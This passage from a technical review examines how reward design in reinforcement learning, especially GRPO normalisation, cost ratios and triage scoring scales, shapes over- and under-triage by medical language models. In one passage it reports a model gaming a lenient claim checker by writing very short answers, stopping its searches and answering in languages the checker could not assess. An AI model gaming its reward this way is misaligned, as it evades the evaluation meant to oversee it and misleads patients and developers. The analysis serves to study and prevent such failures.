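| Probability of a hazard after no alarm | 56% | 4% |

In the written cases, a hazard is more likely than not even when Qwen raises no alarm, so a reward for correctness alone would favour flagging every case. In the real messages, a hazard is unlikely even after an alarm, so the same reward would favour flagging none. If missing a hazard is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, referral is the better choice whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 4.8%. The right decision is then to refer everyone in the written cases, but only the patients with an alarm in the real messages.

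Adding extra dangerous cases to the training set has the same effect on this decision as raising the cost ratio. The odds of a hazard are about 30 times as high in the written cases as in the real messages. A model trained on the written cases with a correctness reward would refer a patient whenever the odds in that set were above 1, which corresponds to real odds above 1 to 30, or a risk above about 3%. A cost ratio of 30 gives the same threshold. The model would therefore send the man with the 8% risk to hospital, although nobody had decided that a miss was 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

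Balancing the training batches also changes the threshold. If half the training cases are emergencies, a correctness reward puts the threshold at the real share of emergencies. For the Medicaid messages that would be 6%, which is equivalent to counting a missed emergency as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who balances the batches only to keep training stable therefore also sets how cautious the model will be.

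This equivalence breaks down if dangerous cases look different in training and in real life. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* notes that teaching cases contain more information and more illness than clinicians usually encounter, and warns that results from them may not apply to people who diagnose themselves online. A model could learn to raise the alarm whenever a patient mentions tearing chest pain, yet still reassure a man with a torn aorta who says only that his chest feels tight after moving furniture. The same training could then cause over-triage in some patients and false reassurance in others.

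*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 360 public radiology teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases but only 8.6% of the routine ones. Given only the patient's history, nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set, while seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases in the routine set. But when the models also saw selected images, five of them scored higher on rare diseases in the routine set too. This is only indirect evidence about emergencies, because rare diseases aren't always dangerous and the two sets used different official lists of rare diseases.

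Older work gives examples of over-calling. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), a language model estimated one patient's chance of pneumonia at 72% before any test, when the reference range was 25% to 42%. After a negative test, it estimated 25%, against a reference range of 10% to 19%. The 553 clinicians overestimated even more, with median answers of 80% and 50%. *The Role of Large Language Models in Medical Education* (2023) describes ChatGPT overweighting possible contact with birds at a zoo when asked about a patient with pneumonia. The paper suggests that exam material overemphasises uncommon diseases, but this explanation rests on an assumption about ChatGPT's training data.

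### Comparing correctness with broader rewards

*Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader reward called Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), which works like GRPO but scores each answer differently. The correct option earns 10 of a possible 12 points. An answer earns another point for separating an intuitive first impression from a step-by-step analysis, half a point if its conclusion refers back to that reasoning, and up to half a point for staying on topic.

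They trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 questions from MedQA, sampling five answers to each. For comparison, they trained a second copy with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the correct option and a general answer format. They repeated both runs on a model that had first learned from worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MedQA and on two exam sets that the models hadn't trained on.

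| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 46.8 | 10.5 |
| GRPO | 50.4 | 49.9 | 12.6 |
| CRPO | 52.4 | 55.1 | 14.9 |
| Worked answers, then GRPO | 51.1 | 48.9 | 12.6 |
| Worked answers, then CRPO | 53.1 | 58.1 | 16.1 |

CRPO was more accurate than GRPO in every comparison, so rewarding the explanation didn't reduce accuracy. On MedQA, GRPO increased unsupported claims from 0.69 to 1.21 per answer. CRPO also increased them, but only to 1.06.

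The measure closest to ruling out a dangerous disease is the number of wrong options the model rejected for a valid reason. Without the worked answers, GRPO lowered this number slightly on all three exams. CRPO raised it above the untrained level on MedQA and MedMCQA but lowered it further on MedXpertQA. Other language models counted these rejections, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still necessary. They also report that GRPO shortened answers sharply, which leaves less text for rejecting wrong options.

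Neither these measures nor CRPO's reward separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. CRPO may help a doctor check the model's reasoning, but it does not change the cost ratio.

Consultations reveal omissions that exam scores can't. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated patients written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed the whole assessment, including every required question and action, in only 29.4%. A reward for the correct diagnosis alone would give full marks to many of those incomplete assessments.

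Fang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on successful consultations and then with GRPO. One GRPO run rewarded only the diagnosis, and the other rewarded the whole assessment. On 50 new cases, the model from the diagnosis-only run diagnosed 44% correctly and completed 10% of assessments, compared with 42% and 6% for the model from the whole-assessment run. These differences are too uncertain to show that either reward was better.

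In *MedAction* (2026), rewarding a model for choosing useful tests as well as for its diagnosis raised its score from 69% to 77% on one set of cases and from 64% to 73% on another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), however, a strict accuracy reward worked better than partial credit for assigning hospital billing codes. A correctness reward suits billing better than triage because a billing code has one right answer and no patient is waiting for it.

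Few experiments count missed dangers before and after training. *ResidencyRL* (2026) reports that missed red flags fell from 45.5% to 31.5% in scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, but its reward covered more than correctness. The closest test of an outcome-only reward is a simulation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026). Average reward often rose while the model failed rare high-risk cases, but the diagnostic test set contained only two such cases.

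No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a correctness reward on missed emergencies in a chatbot that patients use. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model on the same cases with different rewards, then compare both kinds of error on a realistic mix of patients. It would also need a lot of patients, because at the rate in the Medicaid messages, 1,000 messages would contain only about 60 hazards.

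## How the penalty for a miss passes through the training algorithm

A correctness reward sets the referral threshold at one half, and penalizing missed emergencies more heavily lowers it. If correct advice earns 0, an unnecessary referral −1 and a missed emergency −20, the threshold under these rewards is 4.8%, so the man with the 8% risk should go to hospital. But GRPO rescales every reward before the model learns from it, and in the simplest case the rescaling completely removes the effect of the larger penalty.

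### How GRPO cancels the penalty

GRPO converts each rollout's reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout (if positive) or suppresses it (if negative):

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is the set of rollouts for one patient, and the standard deviation measures how widely their rewards vary.

Suppose the man has a torn aorta, and two of eight rollouts send him to hospital. Those two earn 0 and the other six earn −20, so the mean is −15 and the standard deviation is 8.66. Each referral gets an advantage of 15 / 8.66 = 1.73, and each miss gets −5 / 8.66 = −0.58. With a penalty of 2,000, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 100 times as large, so the advantages would be the same.

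The same thing happens for any penalty R and any share q of rollouts that refer. The mean is −R(1 − q) and the standard deviation is R√(q(1 − q)), so R cancels:

Advantage of referral in a dangerous case = R(1 − q) / (R√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q) / q)

If the man is well, the referrals are the mistakes, and their advantage is −√((1 − q) / q).

Losing the penalty does harm only when the model can't tell the two cases apart, as when both patients send the same message. Otherwise, it can learn the right advice for each. Out of 100 men who send the tight-chest message, 8 have an emergency and 92 are well, and the model refers the same share of rollouts for all of them. Eight groups of rollouts push the model towards referral, and each of the other 92 pushes it just as hard towards reassurance. If p is the probability of an emergency, the net push has the sign of p − (1 − p), so it favours referral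 only when p is above one half, the same threshold that the correctness reward set.

This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, derived the cancellation within a group for a system that decides when Microsoft's AI assistant should show an advert. They wanted an unwelcome advert to be penalised more heavily than a missed sale, and found that dividing by the standard deviation preserves which answer is better but not how much better it is. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about any reward with only two values. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had earlier criticised the division for a different reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

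### When part of the ratio survives

The cancellation is exact only if the referral decision determines the whole reward. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails when the reward includes other terms that vary within the group.

A score for clear writing would be such a term. Suppose it is unrelated to the referral and has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the penalty for one unnecessary referral. If a quarter of the rollouts refer, the advantage of right advice over wrong advice is 2.29 in a dangerous case and 0.92 in a harmless one. The model therefore learns as if a miss were 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. This gives a threshold of 29%, so the man still stays at home. If only 5% of rollouts refer, the effective ratio is 4.6. The threshold would therefore change during training as the share of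 referrals changed, even if the designer kept the penalty for a miss the same.

Graded advice also preserves some of the ratio. In a dangerous case, a designer might set a penalty of 5 for "see a GP tomorrow" and 20 for "rest at home". Dividing by the standard deviation keeps those two penalties in proportion, but doubling both would change nothing. With very small groups, even the proportion is lost. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and two rollouts per group, in which only the sign of each difference remains.

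Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also affect how training treats its correct and incorrect answers. In *TIAR* (2026), raising the reward for declining on hard questions raised the group's mean reward, which weakened the reinforcement of the correct answers the model did find.

### Four ways to keep the penalty

To preserve the larger penalty for a miss, a designer can stop dividing advantages by the spread of each group's rewards, divide by the spread of a whole batch instead, weight the advantages, or repeat the dangerous cases. All four methods aim for the same net push towards referral. For 100 men with an 8% risk, that push is 8 × R − 92, where each dangerous case counts for R units and each harmless case for one. Ordinary GRPO gives 8 − 92 whatever R is.

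| Cost ratio | Cheaper advice at 8% risk | Net push, ordinary GRPO | Net push, penalty preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay at home | −84 | −84 |
| 10 | Stay at home | −84 | −12 |
| 20 | Go to hospital | −84 | +68 |
| 100 | Go to hospital | −84 | +708 |

Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. If two of eight rollouts are referrals, each referral gets +15 in a dangerous case and −0.75 in a harmless one, which restores the ratio of 20. Liu and colleagues proposed this change for mathematical reasoning and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

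Zuo and colleagues used this modified GRPO to train a model that decides when to show adverts. The model showed adverts when they were wanted as often as a GPT-5 model working from written instructions, and its false-alarm rate was 39% lower. They didn't train a comparison model with ordinary GRPO, so the improvement can't be credited to the modification. The effective penalty ratio in their reward is 1.5, though anyone copying the reward could take it to be 2. A wrong advert loses 2 points and a missed opportunity loses 1, but a correct decision earns 1, so the two mistakes leave the model 3 and 2 points worse off than a correct decision would.

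*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the division matters when outcomes are uncertain. Models trained to predict such outcomes became overconfident with the division and gave well-calibrated probabilities without it. However, when Bay and Yearick (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, ordinary GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. In triage, the hardest prompts would include emergencies that the model almost never refers.

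**Normalising over the whole batch** divides every advantage in a training step by the same number, so a dangerous case keeps its extra weight. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ViRA* when training a model to find small details in very large photographs. They gave an answer more weight if the model also answered correctly on altered versions of the photograph, and dividing by a separate number for each group would have cancelled that extra weight. With the extra weight, the model got every version right in 63.3% of sets, compared with 58.7% without it.

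The batch has to be large enough to contain emergencies. If each batch held 16 patients like the man, about a quarter of batches would have no emergency. Rewards in those batches would vary little, so dividing by their small standard deviation would magnify the push towards reassurance. In the other batches, the standard deviation would be large, and dividing by it would shrink the large penalties. At a cost ratio of 20, the average push would still be towards keeping him at home with 16 patients per batch, but towards referral with 32.

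**Weighting the advantages** means normalising within each group as usual, then multiplying the result by the penalty for the error, here 20 for a dangerous case and 1 for a harmless one. This keeps the strong reinforcement of rare correct answers that Dr. GRPO removes.

*FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the same order of operations to make a medical image model fairer. It divided each normalised reward by the patient group's mean reward times the square root of the group's size. It then made a similar adjustment for each type of data and applied one scale to the whole batch. Within one type of data, a group of 100 patients with a mean reward of 0.4 gets four times the weight of a group of 400 with a mean of 0.8. Across seven datasets, the method reduced one measure of inequality between groups by 27.2% and raised F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms,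 by 12.49%. The weights reflect how rare and how difficult a group is, so a missed melanoma counts no more than a false alarm in the same group. A cost-sensitive version would need a weight based on harm.

**Repeating dangerous cases** works even with ordinary GRPO, because each copy forms a separate group. If each of the 8 emergencies appears 20 times alongside the 92 harmless cases, emergencies make up 160 of 252 cases (63%). Because this is more than half, the model learns to refer.

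Elkan (2001) proved the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Multiplying the number of harmless cases by t / (1 − t) moves a learner's threshold from one half to t. For a threshold of 1/21 the factor is 1/20, so a designer can keep one harmless case in 20 or include each dangerous one 20 times. The copying or deleting must leave the mix within each class unchanged, so deleting only the obviously harmless patients would break the rule.

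Elkan nevertheless advised against changing the proportions of training examples for the standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time, because it barely altered what they learned. He recommended training on the unaltered data to estimate probabilities, then using those probabilities and the costs to make each decision. A language model trained with GRPO is unlike either kind of learner, so this advice may not apply to it.

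Combining these remedies multiplies their effects. If 8% of real patients have an emergency, training on equal numbers of emergencies and non-emergencies already sets a ratio of 11.5. Also weighting the advantages by 20 raises the ratio to 230 and lowers the threshold to 0.4%. The model would then send a patient with a 1-in-200 risk to hospital, and a designer who looked only at the penalty would think the ratio was 20.

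### Groups in which every rollout misses

All these methods need at least one referral to reinforce. If all eight rollouts tell the man with the torn aorta to rest, each earns −20, the mean is −20 and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from its worst result, however large the penalty.

Bay and Yearick give the probability that a group is unanimous as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the model's probability of referring the patient in each of G rollouts. If the model refers 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous and so provide no training signal. At 1%, the figure is 92%. Increasing the group to 64 rollouts cuts the 66% to about 4% but takes eight times the computation. Repeating the case also helps, since each copy gets fresh rollouts. At a 5% referral rate, 20 copies in groups of eight would give about seven groups with at least one referral. But if the model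 has learned from its starting data never to refer such a patient, neither method will produce a referral to reinforce.

Training on a unanimous group can even reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose all eight rollouts miss the emergency and the four longer ones lose an extra 0.01 for length. The standard deviation is only 0.005, so the short misses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, which trains the model to give false reassurance in fewer words. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in AI agents, where a tiny secondary reward term dominated the training signal whenever every attempt failed.

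The grader can also give every answer in a group the same score even when the answers differ. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes removing questions with fewer than four grading criteria because such short lists often failed to separate good answers from bad ones.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The team used GRPO to train a model that searches the medical literature before answering. A second model, the checker, labelled each claim in the answer as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or neutral. A supported claim scored +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, because the team considered a contradicted claim worse than an unverified one. One of the four checkers they compared labelled over 97% of claims neutral. It therefore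 gave almost every answer the same score, and the −1.5 penalty had practically no effect on training.

The model behind that checker had done well on balanced tests of the same labelling task, so its accuracy there didn't predict the failure. The failure did little visible damage because a separate reward for matching the reference answer still worked. Answers scored 0.599 for similarity to those written by physicians, compared with 0.600 with the best checker. With a checker that approved 86% of claims, the model being trained learned to write very short answers, then to stop searching, and finally to answer in other languages that the checker couldn't assess. For triage, this suggests looking at how a judge's marks vary across the model's own rollouts before trusting any penalty based on them.

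### Capping the miss rate

Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The designer chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, much as American trauma care accepts at most 5% under-triage, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty after each step:

New penalty = old penalty + step size × (measured miss rate − cap)

The penalty rises while the model misses too many emergencies and falls, though never below zero, once it misses fewer than the cap allows.

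Ordinary GRPO can disable this mechanism too. If only the referral decision varies within a group, normalisation cancels the size of the penalty, and the algorithm could raise it forever without changing the advice. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by normalising the main reward and each kind of violation separately, then using the penalties as weights when adding up the resulting advantages.

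On a simulated driving benchmark that scores safety and progress from 0 to 1, normalising each reward before combining them scored 0.774 in ordinary scenes and 0.516 in harder ones. Combining the rewards first scored 0.743 and 0.436. Setting a cap on errors doesn't guarantee that the trained model will stay within it. The target was to stay on the drivable surface in 99% of scenes, but the better method did so in 92.8% of the ordinary ones.

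Triage may also make the penalty oscillate during training. For the men with an 8% risk, referral becomes the better choice once the penalty passes 11.5, so the model learns to refer all of them above that point and none below it. The penalty may therefore climb past 11.5, fall because the model refers everyone and misses no cases, and then climb again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) identifies instability as a general weakness of simple penalty-adjusting methods and proposes a more stable version.

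A cap on misses also doesn't limit over-triage. If the model can't tell these men apart, it has to refer 95% of them to miss at most 5% of the emergencies, and those referrals include 87 of the 92 men who are well. A second cap, on unnecessary referrals, would protect the well men, but the model could meet both caps only by learning to tell the patients apart, perhaps by asking another question.

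In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried constrained training in simulated GP consultations based on 2,428 real records. Their safety cost covered both missed and unnecessary referrals to a specialist, and they capped the penalty at 6. The test set contained 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

| Training | Missed referrals, of 201 | Unnecessary referrals, of 284 |
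|---|---|---|
| None | 180 (89.6%) | 60 (21.1%) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 168 (83.6%) | 81 (28.5%) |
| Constrained GRPO | 165 (82.1%) | 74 (26.1%) |

Ordinary GRPO made 12 fewer misses but 21 more unnecessary referrals. The constrained version did slightly better on both, but the differences of three and seven patients are small enough to be due to chance. It still missed four out of five patients who needed a specialist.

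## Scoring triage levels

Most triage systems have more than two levels, so errors differ in size. Telling a man with a torn aorta to see a doctor tomorrow is a smaller error than telling him to rest at home, although either could kill him. A designer who scores advice by level has to decide how heavily to penalize each size of error, both when the advice is too urgent and when it is not urgent enough.

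### Two kinds of scale

About 94% of American emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is level 1. A patient who is newly confused, in severe pain or distress, or at high risk of getting worse is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources they will need, counting all blood tests as one kind and a scan as another. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. The nurse then checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if any are abnormal.

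The man with the tight chest is level 2 if the nurse suspects a heart attack. Otherwise he is probably level 3, because an ECG and a blood test count as two resources. The step from 2 to 3 therefore separates patients in possible danger from stable ones. A score that counts levels treats that step as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which only separates patients who need one kind of resource from those who need none.

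The ESI is also designed for patients who have already come to hospital. Someone asking a chatbot for advice needs to know whether to go, so *AcuityBench* uses a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

### What each score teaches

Suppose 40% of the men who might send the tight-chest message need only home monitoring, 22% need a doctor within weeks, 30% need one within 24 to 48 hours and 8% need the emergency department. The table gives the average penalty for each answer under five scoring methods.

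- **Exact match** costs 1 for any wrong level.
- **Distance** costs 1 for each level between the answer and the correct level.
- **Squared distance** costs 1 for an error of one level, 4 for two and 9 for three.
- **Three-to-one distance** costs 3 per level of under-triage and 1 per level of over-triage.
- **A full cost matrix** sets a separate cost for every combination of correct level and answer. The one here copies the three-to-one costs, except that any answer short of the emergency department costs 20 if the man has an emergency.

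| Answer | Exact match | Distance | Squared distance | Three-to-one | Cost matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 0.60 | 1.06 | 2.14 | 3.18 | 4.06 |
| Doctor within weeks | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 2.90 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 2.62 |
| Emergency department now | 0.92 | 1.94 | 4.78 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

Each of the four answers is best under at least one score. Staying at home scores best under exact match, an appointment within weeks under distance and squared distance, an appointment within 24 to 48 hours under the three-to-one penalty, and the emergency department under the cost matrix.

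To see where the three-to-one answer comes from, start at the least urgent level and consider moving up one. Let F be the probability that the correct level is the current one or a less urgent one, and let under-triage cost k times as much per level as over-triage. Moving up adds 1 to the penalty with probability F and saves k otherwise, so it is worthwhile if:

k × (1 − F) > F, or F < k / (k + 1)

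The best answer is the lowest level at which F reaches k / (k + 1), which statisticians call the k / (k + 1) quantile. When k is 3, this is the 75th percentile of urgency. For the man, F is 40% at home monitoring, 62% at an appointment within weeks and 92% at an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, so the best answer is an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. When k is 1, the best answer is the median. The emergency department becomes the best answer for him only when k exceeds 11.5, the same break-even ratio as for a choice between hospital and home.

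Squared distance instead favours the level closest to the average, which may be wrong for every condition the patient might have. If a patient has a 60% chance of needing only home monitoring and a 40% chance of an emergency, the average squared penalty is 3.6 for staying at home, 2.2 for an appointment within weeks, 2.8 for one within 24 to 48 hours and 5.4 for the emergency department. A model would learn to recommend an appointment within weeks, which is unnecessary if home monitoring is enough and far too late in an emergency. With the three-to-one penalty, it would learn to send this patient to the emergency department.

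Researchers often measure triage accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each error by the square of its distance from the reference level. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to score six language models, whose answers clustered at ESI levels 2 and 3. The paper used the metric only for evaluation, so it didn't cause the clustering, but training on it would further encourage answers near the middle. Weighted kappa also gives little weight to small errors, even when they are frequent. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong level in 28% of 50 cases and still had a weighted kappa of 0.902.

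Ordinary GRPO can cancel k, as it cancels a simple penalty for a miss. If the man has a torn aorta, every wrong rollout under-triages him, so k multiplies every penalty in the group and cancels out. Within a group, k matters only when the correct level is in the middle and some rollouts under-triage while others over-triage.

### Raising the penalty for under-triage

In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors as they raised the ratio. CRS-Triage is a supervised classifier that can abstain, not a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It learned from hospital records that already included an ESI level, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot.

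The classifier reads a patient's vital signs, basic details and main complaint, then gives a probability for each ESI level. The training penalty multiplies each probability by that level's distance from the recorded one, with a larger weight for levels that are less urgent than the recorded one, and adds up the results. Qiang and colleagues tried four ratios between the two weights on MIMIC-IV-ED, a set of 418,100 visits to a Boston hospital, and on a second dataset called MC-MED. These are the error rates when the classifier had to answer every case:

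| Penalty ratio | Under-triage, MIMIC-IV-ED | Over-triage, MIMIC-IV-ED | Under-triage, MC-MED | Over-triage, MC-MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

On the Boston data, raising the ratio from 1 to 3 reduced under-triage by 3.4 percentage points and increased over-triage by 2.5, so total errors fell slightly. Raising it from 3 to 5 reduced under-triage by another 1.6 points but increased over-triage by 3.4. Qiang and colleagues call 3 a practical compromise, based on the classifier's performance and not on the harm each error does to patients.

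Equal penalties gave a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the five levels) of 0.744, slightly better than the 0.742 for a penalty ratio of 3. A developer choosing by that score would pick the version that under-triages 13.0% of patients over the one that under-triages 9.6%.

The penalty was only one of several training objectives, so a ratio of 3 doesn't necessarily put the answers exactly at the 75th percentile. The error rates also count a level-4 patient placed at level 5 the same as a level-1 patient placed at level 3, so they don't measure how many dangerous cases the classifier missed.

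When the classifier could abstain on a fifth of the Boston cases, under-triage among the rest fell to 4.7%. Hospital nurses can take over the cases it abstains on, but a chatbot advising a patient at home would still have to make a triage decision by telling them where to go.

### A stepped reward for urgency and red flags

Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, did put triage levels into a reinforcement learning reward. They trained a 31-billion-parameter language model on maternal and child health cases, with four rollouts per case. The reward gave a weight of 1/3 to the diagnosis, 5/18 to important findings, 1/6 to urgency and 2/9 to management. The urgency score works as follows:

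| Correct level | Answer "routine" | Answer "urgent" | Answer "emergent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Urgent | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Emergent | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Calling an emergency routine scores −1, which is 2 points worse than the right answer. Calling a routine case emergent is 1 point worse, so missing the emergency is penalized only twice as much. If a patient has either an emergency or a routine complaint, "emergent" becomes the best answer only when the risk of an emergency passes one third. For a man with an 8% risk, the model would earn an average of 0.84 for "routine" and 0.08 for "emergent". Between "urgent" and "emergent", the threshold is 41%.

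After weighting, a response that calls an emergency routine loses 0.33 of the total reward, the same as one that gets the diagnosis completely wrong. A response that misses red flags can lose more, up to 0.56 of the total reward. If a case has red flags, a response that covers at least 75% of the listed findings scores 1, one that covers 40% to 75% scores 0.40, and one that covers less scores −1. A response that mentions three of four findings therefore scores 1 even if the fourth is the most dangerous.

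A program gives credit for a listed finding if any word of more than three letters from it appears anywhere in the response or the model's written reasoning. A response containing "severe" would therefore get credit for "severe headache", even if it never mentioned a headache.

The training cases favor over-triage. Of the 1,000 cases, 571 were emergent, 397 urgent and 32 routine, so a model that always answered "emergent" would average an urgency score of 0.69. The team also used a setting named after Dr. GRPO, but it kept the division by each group's standard deviation, so the ratio between the urgency penalties wouldn't stay fixed during training.

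Adewuyi and colleagues didn't report whether the reward changed under-triage or over-triage. They tested diagnosis on 217 pairs of similar cases. The model diagnosed both cases correctly in 132 pairs before reinforcement learning and 138 after.

### When "refer today" counts as safe

Merging two triage levels in a score can also hide under-triage. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Anthonio and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. For each case, the models had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them today and referring them now. The correct answer was "refer now" in 100 cases, "refer today" in 60 and "treat here" in 40.

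An earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model chose "treat here". By that lenient measure, all three models caught every emergency. The result is different under a strict measure that accepts only "refer now".

| Model | Emergencies caught, lenient | Emergencies caught, strict | "Treat here" cases kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 21 of 40 |
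| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 31 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 38 of 40 |

Llama 3.1 8B answered "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies, including cases of meningitis and sepsis, which can kill within that time. On the lenient measure, it would have looked like the best of the three models, because it seemed to catch every emergency and referred the fewest patients unnecessarily. Used as a reward, the lenient measure would give a model nothing extra for choosing "refer now" over "refer today".

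Over-triage was the main problem for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered "refer now" in 51 of the 60 cases that needed only same-day referral. Anthonio and Olawuyi propose an illustrative cost matrix in which treating an emergency at the centre costs 20, delaying it until later that day costs 8, treating a "refer today" patient at the centre costs 5, and unnecessary urgency costs between 1 and 3. Applying these costs to the published counts gives an average of about 3.8 per patient for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper prints different averages, which don't follow from its own counts and costs. Answering "refer now" every time would average 1.2, which is better than Llama 3.1 8B. But half of these cases were emergencies, so that policy would do much worse in an ordinary clinic.

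Other measures have similar gaps. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) defines severe under-triage as an error of at least two levels, which would exclude all 77 delayed emergencies. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) counts one level of over-triage as correct. This protects patients with emergencies, but a model could move many other patients up a level without lowering that part of its score.

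### Errors in the reference levels

All these scores depend on the reference level being right. In the Boston records behind CRS-Triage, that level is the one the triage nurse assigned (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026). The handbook itself cites studies in which staff using the ESI chose the right level only 59% of the time.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton et al., 2023), the largest study of such errors, compared the levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with the care patients went on to receive. By this standard, 32.2% of the levels were wrong; 3.3% were too low in urgency and 28.9% were too high. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who turned out to need critical treatment. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. A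 model trained on these levels could learn the same bias.

Some reasonable triage decisions look wrong in hindsight. If a nurse places a patient at level 2 and the doctors then use fewer than two kinds of resource, the patient counts as over-triaged, even if the nurse had good reason to suspect a stroke. Sax and colleagues also judged that about two-thirds of the under-triage may have mattered less clinically. Their study covered version 4 of the ESI, which is no longer current.

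The triage error rate depends heavily on the standard of comparison. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies and found that the ESI failed to flag about 18% of patients who soon died or went to intensive care. They note that there is no generally accepted standard for urgency. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites an error rate of about 17% even among trained staff. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level as physicians for only 53.1% of about 1,500 children.

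Agreement was much better in some small studies. Three clinicians in the study by Srirag and colleagues each had a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.887 against the reference levels in 50 conversations. But a language model had written those conversations from records with known ESI levels, which may have made the levels easier to recognise than with real patients.

Doctors also disagree about the advice that people need before they reach hospital. For *AcuityBench*, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases, and they disagreed too much on 217 of them for there to be a single correct level. Training on all five ratings would preserve that disagreement, but with k above 4, the highest-scoring answer would always be the most cautious physician's rating.

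Large penalties magnify labelling errors in the same way. When k is 20, the best answer is the 95.2nd percentile of the reference levels. If 5% of patients with a harmless complaint are mislabelled as emergencies, and nothing in their messages distinguishes them from the rest, the model learns to send everyone with that complaint to hospital.

Nurse-assigned levels already include some caution, as does an answer key based on doctors' advice. Nurses in the Californian study over-triaged about nine patients for each one they under-triaged. Adding a three-to-one penalty, as CRS-Triage does, counts some of that caution twice. It also penalises the classifier for giving a patient a less urgent level than the nurse did, even when the nurse's level was too urgent.

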